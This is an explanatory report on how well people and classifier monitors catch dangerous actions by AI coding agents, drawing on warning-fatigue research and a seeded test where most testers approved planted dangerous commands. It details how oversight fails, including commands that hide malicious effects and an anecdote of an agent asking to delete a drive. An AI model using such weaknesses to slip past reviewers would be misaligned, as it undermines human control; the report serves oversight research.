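# Removing Judgments Humans Cannot Reliably Make from AI Oversight

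## What is a human judgment in an oversight loop, and when is it unreliable?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means putting people in a position to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to do something about it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In practice, oversight is often one person making a yes-or-no judgment about one thing, such as a radiologist checking what software has marked on a scan or a programmer reading a command that an AI system wants to run. Researchers can measure how often that person is right. Psychologists did so for other kinds of watchkeeping long before there were AI systems to watch, and their results give reason for caution. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

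*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. It models oversight as a loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The term *oversight loop* is slightly broader and means any repeated process in which a person, a rule or another model checks what an AI system does or produces, and the result changes what the system does next or what it learns. The human judgment comes in the middle of the loop, when someone weighs the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

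### One task, four judgments

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as any system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks such an agent to replace the shop's outdated password library and write a short memo on why the new one is safer.

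The agent first tries to run a command that downloads the new library, but it has to wait for the developer to allow or refuse the command. This is a *permission prompt*, a request from an agent for approval of one specific action before it runs. It is one kind of *gate*, a point at which an action stops until a person, a rule or a model lets it through. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined, and notes that a job of about this size can trigger dozens of prompts. The developer is watching for plainly destructive commands and for *overreach*, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner described an agent that asked to delete the C drive.

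The memo comes next, and it cites a security advisory. No gate checks this citation, so unless the developer decides to open the advisory, nobody finds out whether it exists or says what the memo claims.

Then a colleague reviews the changed code before it joins the shop's main codebase. This review is also a gate, but people find ways to get through it quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described several shortcuts, including treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

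Last, the tool shows two versions of the memo, and the person picks the better one. That choice may become training data for the next model. A wrong choice does no immediate harm, but it may train the model to write more memos like the worse one.

A person can be present for all four without overseeing them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes silently defective and sometimes visibly broken. They distinguished between how vigilant participants felt, how much they checked, and whether their checks could have revealed the defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, and much of their checking was too generic to find anything.

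### Poor discrimination and a lenient threshold

A check's *catch rate* is the share of bad items it stops; the bad items it lets through are misses. Its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable items it stops. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming items that are bad, and it does not depend on the reviewer.

Signal detection theory, which began in the study of the senses, is the standard way to think about the first two. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains it plainly. Every item gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad items give more on average, but the bell curves for good and bad items overlap, so some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look ordinary. The observer sets a threshold and objects to any item whose evidence exceeds it. The distance between the curves is called *sensitivity* (d′), and the position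 of the threshold is called the *criterion* (c). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the same distinction between sensitivity and criterion to people who look for errors in AI output.

Both numbers follow from the two rates. With H for the catch rate, F for the false-block rate and Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

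d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

A positive c means the reviewer is lenient and needs a lot of evidence before objecting. As an example, two hypothetical reviewers each catch half of the bad items.

| | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | c | Both rates if the threshold moves to neutral (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 | catches 85%, wrongly blocks 15% |
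| Reviewer B | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 | catches 60%, wrongly blocks 40% |

Suppose reviewer A can tell good work from bad quite well but approves too much. Asking A to be stricter would catch more bad work, though it would also block more good work. Reviewer B mostly can't tell the difference, so a stricter B would block more of both without getting better at separating them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to AI models acting as overseers, shows that a judge's accuracy can change because it sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious, and that a single accuracy score cannot separate the two. The same confusion can occur in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that Article 14 addresses only excessive trust in AI, and so may push providers to design systems that people trust too little. That would make people quicker to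 reject the AI's output without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

Where should the threshold be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the textbook answer for someone checking AI-assisted work. The best policy is to object when the evidence is at least β* times likelier to come from a bad item than from a good one, where

β* = (share of good items ÷ share of bad items) × (stakes on a good item ÷ stakes on a bad item)

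and the stakes are the value of getting that kind of item right plus the cost of getting it wrong. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the first factor is 999. With equal stakes a sensible reviewer would then approve nearly everything. A neutral threshold makes sense only if the stakes on a dangerous request are about a thousand times those on a harmless one. For a command that could wipe a customer database they may well be. For one that could delete a scratch file they aren't, and the developer who waves it through is behaving reasonably.

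### What an approval rate can and cannot tell you

The low base rate of dangerous actions also makes the approval rate, the most obvious measure of whether people are paying attention, nearly useless. If 10 of 10,000 permission prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 99.9%, while someone who clicks "allow" without reading approves 100%.

A somewhat lower approval rate doesn't show whether people catch dangerous requests either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. On the same invented base rate, that means 300 refusals in 10,000. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous requests, for a catch rate of 100% and a false-block rate of 2.9%, or none of them, for a catch rate of zero and a false-block rate of 3.0%. Anthropic takes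 the 97% as a sign of reflexive clicking, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude puts to them. That difference offers some support for Anthropic's reading, but a plan gives people far more to disagree with than a request to list a folder.

Logs can't be used to tell whether a human check works, because an approved dangerous request looks like every other approved request until something breaks. A *seeded test* can measure this. Someone who knows the right answer places a known bad item among the real ones and records whether the check stops it. Airports have done this for years with software called threat image projection, which adds stored pictures of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,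 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88% at the airport studied. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Anthropic has run a seeded test on permission prompts, with 1,053 paid testers.

Seeded tests also have weaknesses. In ratings by 51 screeners, 34% of a sample of the projected images contained a visual flaw or showed a scene no attacker would arrange, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Obvious fakes may inflate a screener's score. A test with only bad items measures only the catch rate, so it can't distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B. Testing people also does not necessarily improve their performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases into breast screening did not raise sensitivity above that of ordinary double screening.

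### Why people miss things

A low catch rate shows that a check is failing, but not why. Gaube and colleagues offer a useful order for finding the cause. They first ask whether the overseer has the relevant information, then whether they can notice it, then whether they interpret it correctly, and only then whether they have the authority and means to act. Seven causes account for most failures at the first three steps, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

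*Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. When people pay less attention to warnings because there are too many or they are of too little value, this is called *alert fatigue*. With permission prompts, it is called *approval fatigue*. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had grown less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of inattention are probably higher. The remedy is to send fewer signals or make the important ones look different, rather than to tell people to read more carefully, which doesn't address the cause.

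The second cause is time on the job. Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching for rare, brief signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, with a robust drop after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. Researchers still disagree about whether tired watchers see less well, demand more evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking for stretches. Habituation is one of the proposed explanations, so the first two causes are hard to separate. Breaks are easy to provide, but habituation may well outlast them.

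Even fresh, attentive people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds became far more lenient (a standardised difference of 1.80), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Shifts tended to be bigger in smaller studies, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals did no better than novices.

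In that meta-analysis, feedback after every item, which helps against fading attention, went with a larger shift, presumably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to counter the effect. The one that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, followed by the normal stream without feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Anyone designing a review queue therefore has to know whether the problem is fading attention or this shift.

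*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A machine that is usually right is enough to cause it, even when the reviewer is neither bored nor flooded with prompts. A regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described examining the system's work at first and then letting it run "once I know it is doing a good job". Some remedies make people think about the problem for themselves before or while they see the machine's answer.

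Sometimes an attentive reviewer lacks the information needed to make a judgment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and one interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what an agent's helper agents are doing. Missing information calls for a better display or log. In other cases, the evidence is on the screen but the reviewer lacks the expertise to interpret it. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had evidence of the defect in front of them and misinterpreted it. Displaying more information won't fix that, but training or a different reviewer might.

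The last cause is deception, where someone has arranged the evidence so that a competent person will draw the wrong conclusion. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) put people in charge of agents that operate websites by clicking, on pages with manipulative designs such as trick questions and bad default settings. Participants mixed reactive monitoring with passive acceptance, though they almost always looked closely when a prompt explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order. The other causes operate whether or not anyone means harm, but a deceiver adapts and will exploit whichever of them is easiest to use. Rest and training offer little protection against that. Giving the reviewer evidence the deceiver could not have written, or making the harmful action impossible, helps more.

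These remedies can conflict. Hallsworth observes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the same person can have too much to verify and too little to do on the same day, and that the two problems call for almost opposite responses.

### Five options

The system's designer has five options for any judgment in the loop: keep it, support it, enforce the rule structurally, give the judgment to a model, or drop it. The developer at the online shop could encounter all five in one afternoon.

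Keeping a judgment means leaving it with a person, unchanged. For example, the developer decides whether the shop should change its password library at all, because that depends on what the business wants. Supporting a judgment means a person still makes it, but under better conditions. The memo could show the cited passage next to the claim it is meant to back up, and the code reviewer could get smaller changes and more time.

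*Structural enforcement* means designing a system so that a forbidden action cannot happen, whatever anyone decides at the time. If the agent works in a sealed-off copy of the shop with no password for the live database, nobody has to spot the command that would erase it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Rules also work poorly for judgments that depend on meaning. For example, whether deleting all the temporary files is harmless depends on what this developer keeps in them.

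In *automated review*, an AI model, rather than a person or a fixed rule, decides whether an action proceeds. Unlike a person, the model doesn't get bored after many requests. Wang and colleagues object that it has to infer intentions only the user knows from instructions as loose as "fix this bug". They also object that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the reviewing model in the same way. Both objections are serious, though a tired person's click on "allow" is not very reliable evidence of intent either.

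The last option is to stop asking for the judgment, which is sensible when the action is harmless or easy to undo. When Salerno and colleagues asked which permissions people were more likely to grant, 98.1% chose read-only access, so a developer who is prompted before every file the agent reads mostly learns to click through. Users also turn off prompts themselves, but less selectively. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

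## What did consent forms, security warnings and hospital alerts show about repeated prompts?

Software was stopping to request permission before AI agents did. Websites prompt visitors to accept their terms, browsers prompt them to confirm before continuing to a suspicious page, and hospital systems prompt doctors to confirm a prescription. Researchers have recorded tens of millions of responses to these prompts. Users clicked through nearly all consent forms, but most people obeyed several of the browser warnings, contrary to the common summary that users click through everything.

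### Consent forms that almost nobody reads

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The terms take 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal speed. Participants spent 51 seconds on them on average, and 93% agreed to them. 74% of participants used a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy.

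Only 2% noticed the clauses about data sharing and the child, yet 7% declined the terms. Most of the people who declined had therefore missed those clauses too, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone has found a problem.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. The participants were undergraduates from one large class, and according to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the researchers told them their university was working with NameDrop. A student could reasonably assume that somebody there had read the terms.

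Real shoppers rarely read contract terms either. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They were testing the informed-minority hypothesis from the economics of contracts, which holds that sellers must offer decent terms to everybody if a few buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

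Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, a related study of software shoppers, found that hardly anyone read the licence and that displaying it more prominently had little effect on how many did. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided.

Part of the explanation is habit. *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that a polite request would get more people to agree. The more a dialog looked like a standard licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything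 that looked like one. If so, habituation to one prompt can spread to others that look like it, even if they come from a different program and concern a different matter.

People see requests for consent far more often in cookie banners than in licences. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues spent four months varying the banner on a German online shop, with 82,890 visitors. In one experiment, they changed its position on the screen. In another, they changed the number of options and highlighted or pre-selected some of them to nudge visitors. Both the position and the nudges affected what visitors did.

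In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw on ordinary websites. The most effective trick was hiding the other options behind an extra click. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner used no tricks, so many of them may not mind being tracked. We can't tell from an "accept" click whether someone didn't mind or didn't think about it.

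Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried to interrupt the habit by giving 167 people consent notices with coloured highlighting, a social cue or a timer. They found no statistically significant difference in which buttons people clicked, though with so few people spread over several designs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Leaving tracking off unless people opted in did reduce acceptance, without requiring anyone to pay more attention.

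### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

By 2013 many security researchers had concluded that warnings were as useless as licence agreements. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this using Chrome and Firefox usage reports, which covered 25.4 million malware, phishing and SSL warnings shown during normal browsing. A malware warning means a site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may be trying to trick people, for example into giving up a password. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm it has a private connection to the real site.

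| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% (test version of the browser) | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of these six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, and in one of them between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through SSL warnings. Older warning designs explain some of the gap, but the laboratory setting also contributed. When another team repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on AI oversight that use invented tasks and harmless files could make people look careless for the same reason.

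People obeyed malware warnings much more than SSL warnings, most likely because malware warnings were almost always right. Both browsers based them on Google's list of known bad sites, which had a negligible error rate. But a badly configured server sets off the same SSL warning as an eavesdropper. Earlier research had found such false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL.

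That can't explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt considered several causes. One was that Chrome blocked people from continuing to some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out the warnings that people were probably most likely to obey. They estimated that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

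Firefox also remembered a decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at each visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would record one refusal and nine click-throughs, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Approval rates for AI agents have this problem too. An agent that remembers which commands its user has allowed will have a lower approval rate than one that asks every time, even if both users are equally careful.

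A year later, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tested how much of the gap design explained. The researchers showed a random group of Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and click-through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for a final confirmation box that the copy lacked, they concluded that design explained between a third and a half of the gap. Most of the individual features they tried had no useful effect. A drawing of a policeman staring at the user did not help, and a drawing of a criminal lowered click-through by 1.4 points. An extra click also deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step past the Firefox-style warning also took the second.

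This seems to contradict the cookie experiment, in which an extra click was the most powerful trick. A plausible explanation is that people facing a browser warning already know they want to visit the website, and one more click won't stop them. Many people facing a cookie banner just want it to go away, so they click the nearest button. If that's right, an extra confirmation step will do little to stop a developer who has already decided that the agent should proceed.

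There are some signs that people read the warnings. Chrome stated the specific problem in the main text, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox put the specific problem in a second dialog, where it had little effect on what users did. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more detail on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the data opened "Technical Details".

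People also decided quickly. Of those who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common type of error fastest and at the highest rate. Akhawe and Felt take this as evidence of warning fatigue, and it may be. But they compared only three types of error, and the most common may also be the one people had most often found harmless.

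### How quickly attention wears off

Before installing an app, Android users once saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading their contacts or sending text messages. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users and watched others install an app on their own phones. Of the 24 people in the main laboratory analysis, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the list existed. Three of those who knew about it said they had stopped looking. About 90% of apps showed such a list, and one woman said she had stopped worrying about location tracking because so many apps asked for it.

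People who did look at the permissions often misunderstood them. Survey respondents each answered three questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Those who said they had checked permissions the last time they installed an app got 30% of the answers right, compared with 19% for everyone else. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Even allowing for this strict marking, the results suggest that getting everyone to read the list of permissions would have helped less than its designers might have hoped.

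These studies looked at people who had already seen many prompts. To see habituation as it happens, researchers have to follow the same people over time. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time they saw a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and across the week, recovering only partly overnight. Because scans can't show whether people stop obeying warnings in daily life, the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students.

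The students had to install and rank three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before starting, they passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including one that let an app delete their photos and one that let it charge their credit card. The researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they approved too many dangerous apps. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%.

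The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 70 in all. The result is worrying for AI agents because an agent can produce that many prompts in a few jobs.

The students may also have learned, correctly, that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad ever happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for a second group, whose warning changed its appearance each time, and that group still rejected 76% at the end. So repeating the same design seems to do some harm of its own. But the second group's rejection rate also fell, by 11 points, and the lack of consequences may be part of the reason.

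Vance and colleagues analysed only the 2,695 warnings that listed a forbidden permission. They don't report how often students turned down the other 4,553, so we know the catch rate but not the false-block rate. Without that rate, we can't rule out that the second group was simply more suspicious, but this is unlikely because students had to install three apps a day and probably couldn't reject everything.

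*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is that clinicians are overloaded, in which case they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The second is that clinicians grow numb to a particular alert, in which case they should accept it less often in the months after it first appears.

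Each additional reminder in a visit went with a 30% drop in the likelihood that the clinician would accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The amount of work, measured by the number of patients and visits, made no difference to acceptance, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time.

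This doesn't fully match the students' decline over three weeks. One difference is that each new reminder concerned a different patient and so carried some new information, while a repeat for the same patient carried almost none. Ancker and colleagues observed ordinary practice and didn't assign alerts at random, so sicker patients may explain part of the pattern. But their results suggest that an agent asking the same question six times in one job may do more damage than a developer's tiredness after a long working day.

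People are also more likely to miss dangerous cases when those cases are rare. About a third of the warnings in the students' experiment were dangerous, far more than anyone would meet in real life. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that the effect of rarity, which Wolfe's group had found in the laboratory, also occurs in a working clinic. They added test cases to the normal workload of a breast screening practice, where cancer is rare, and expert radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

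### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are usually being sensible. The advice protects them from rare losses but takes a little effort every day, and across millions of people that effort can easily outweigh the losses. As far as Herley could tell, for example, virtually all the certificate warnings that users saw were false alarms.

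This is the same trade-off between base rate and stakes that sets a sensible reviewer's threshold. Suppose that one SSL warning in 10,000 signals a real attack and that turning back wastes two minutes. Obeying the warning is worthwhile only if an attack would be worse for the user than losing about 20,000 minutes, or eight working weeks. An attack might be that bad on an online bank's site but plainly wouldn't be on a recipe site. Malware warnings are hardly ever false, so it makes sense to turn back from them, and most people did.

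This argument is a strong defence of users, and it puts the blame on whoever designed a system with so many false alarms. But it justifies ignoring warnings only on average. Someone who has learned that nearly all warnings are false will also dismiss a real one unless they look closely enough to notice the difference, and by then habit may have stopped them from looking.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 drug alerts and found that doctors and other prescribers had overridden 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% to be appropriate, meaning that the prescriber was right and the alert wasn't useful.

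Prescribers overrode about 77% of alerts about a patient's allergies and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Prescribers were therefore dismissing the useful kidney alerts at almost the same rate as the much less useful allergy alerts. Neither the override rates alone nor the overall figure of 53% could have shown this.

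Hospitals could remove most of the allergy alerts, which would do little harm and might make the kidney alerts stand out. For the most dangerous combinations, some systems don't allow an override.

### Better warnings and what they improved

Google's engineers redesigned Chrome's SSL warning because of the 70% click-through rate. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues write that they wanted people to understand the risk or, if that failed, at least to turn back. They rewrote the text in plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". They then compared the versions in a field experiment with several thousand warnings per version.

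| Version | Turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout (grey) | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout (yellow) | 53.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the grey version of the warning to everyone, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. This is good evidence that warnings can work, and the effect wasn't just novelty, because the share was still 61% several months later.

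The new warning text barely improved understanding. In online surveys with 7,537 responses, the team asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. The correct answer was that a hacker could read their email, and the other option was that their computer could get malware. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, compared with 38% with the old text. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Most people also thought that ignoring a warning on one website would expose everything, including the documents on their computer.

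In signal detection terms, the redesign clearly changed people's threshold, but there is no evidence that it improved their sensitivity. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know whether the additional people who turned back were the ones in danger. This uncertainty was acceptable for Google because turning back from a website is usually a minor inconvenience, and if more visitors leave, the site's owner has a reason to fix the certificate.

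People did have some ability to tell when a situation was risky, however. In the same surveys, they rated an attack as more likely to succeed while they were paying bills than while they were watching films. The result was similar for all the warning texts, which suggests that people already knew this before they read the warnings. A prompt that makes the stakes obvious could use that knowledge. Firefox's hidden error details also support making the stakes obvious, since information can't affect a decision if people don't see it in time.

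The changing warnings that Vance and colleagues tested slow the decline in attention, but they don't explain anything better or make refusal easier. They are useful if people already know what to look for, as the students did after their quiz. Someone who doesn't understand a permission still won't understand it when the warning's appearance changes.

### What carries over to AI agents

Frequent, mostly harmless prompts from an AI agent will almost certainly wear people down too. The same pattern appears in brain scans, on phones and in clinics, though researchers disagree about the mechanism. Böhme and Köpsell's result points to a further danger specific to agents. If a request to list a folder and a request to delete a database arrive in the same box with the same buttons, people learn to approve the harmful requests by approving the harmless ones.

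It's less clear that a better-looking prompt would keep working. Chrome's redesign did, but most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. The students saw nearly five a day, and even their changing warnings became less effective within three weeks. Wang and colleagues describe jobs in which an agent asks for permission dozens of times. No experiment described here tested a warning design at close to that rate over months, so there is little reason to expect a redesigned permission prompt to match Chrome's 25-point gain.

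Expertise could help, since a programmer is far more likely to understand a command than a typical phone owner was to understand an Android permission. But understanding a risk doesn't guarantee caution. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Chrome's most experimental version, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, while ordinary users clicked through 23.2%. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings about four times as often as Windows users. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and some of these people may have had good reasons to feel safe. Still, the developers who supervise coding agents are more like these groups than like the general public.

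A bad command can destroy a week's work in a second, whereas NameDrop has never led to the loss of a child. A developer who has lost work this way will probably read the next prompts more carefully. But if an agent sends a password to an attacker, the developer may not find out for months, and has no reason to be more careful in the meantime because every approval seems to have been fine.

Agent prompts also lack a protection that consent forms and apps have, at least in theory. Thousands of people see the same licence or install the same app, so a few careful readers can warn the rest. In the Android study, a quarter of the laboratory participants had learned about permissions from reviews. When an agent writes a command for one developer's files, only that developer sees it, so nobody else can warn them about it.

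Browser security warnings differ most from an agent's permission prompts in what counts as a good answer. Akhawe and Felt could aim for a click-through rate of zero because people rarely lose much by leaving a suspicious website. But an agent is useless if its user refuses everything. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 permission prompts are dangerous, and a forceful new design raises refusals from 3% to 30%. At least 2,690 of the 2,700 extra refusals would block something harmless, and users would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off.

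## How often do people catch a dangerous permission request from an AI agent?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which 1,053 people each received one planted, clearly dangerous request from a coding agent, and 13.6% of them refused it. The students in the app-store experiment did much better, even after three weeks of warnings. One difference is that the students saw a list of named permissions, while an agent's prompt usually contains a line of code.

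### What a permission prompt leaves out

A coding agent does much of its work by writing commands, lines of text that make the computer run a program. Wang and colleagues found that most permission prompts in commercial products consist of the raw command on a single line. File edits often come with a preview of the lines that will change, but commands usually don't, even though a command can change far more. By default, the agent Manus gives even less information, asking only whether to allow the action.

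A permission prompt can show a short command without showing everything the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. Programmers run files like this every day, and the prompt doesn't display their contents. Another example is `cargo build`, a routine command for turning source code into a working program. If the project relies on a malicious package, the command can also read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described a similar attack on his blog in August 2026. A package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data.

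A long command puts more of the information on the screen, but takes work to read. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, someone asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt contained a small program that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The user could choose to approve it and never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files. A user who only wanted to change one word could therefore end up approving future changes to other files.

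*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested how much the missing information matters, using AI approvers instead of people. Each dangerous task had a safe twin, in which the corresponding command did no harm. The approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no report of the command's effects, and 1.0% when it had one. With the report, it also stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. People may fail in different ways from a model, but even a rested expert who reads every word can't reliably distinguish two requests that look alike on the screen, so some dangerous requests will get through.

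### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment used commands meant to be clearly dangerous. The company hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

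Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier used for automated review in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic published the two totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
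| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had checked every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. Perhaps the commands the classifier missed were less obvious, and so harder for people to catch too. Either way, the testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier.

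Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so they may reach 50 within a morning.

This drop is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, and it fits the decline that Vance and colleagues saw in their students. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the study compares different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the timing of the planted command was chosen.

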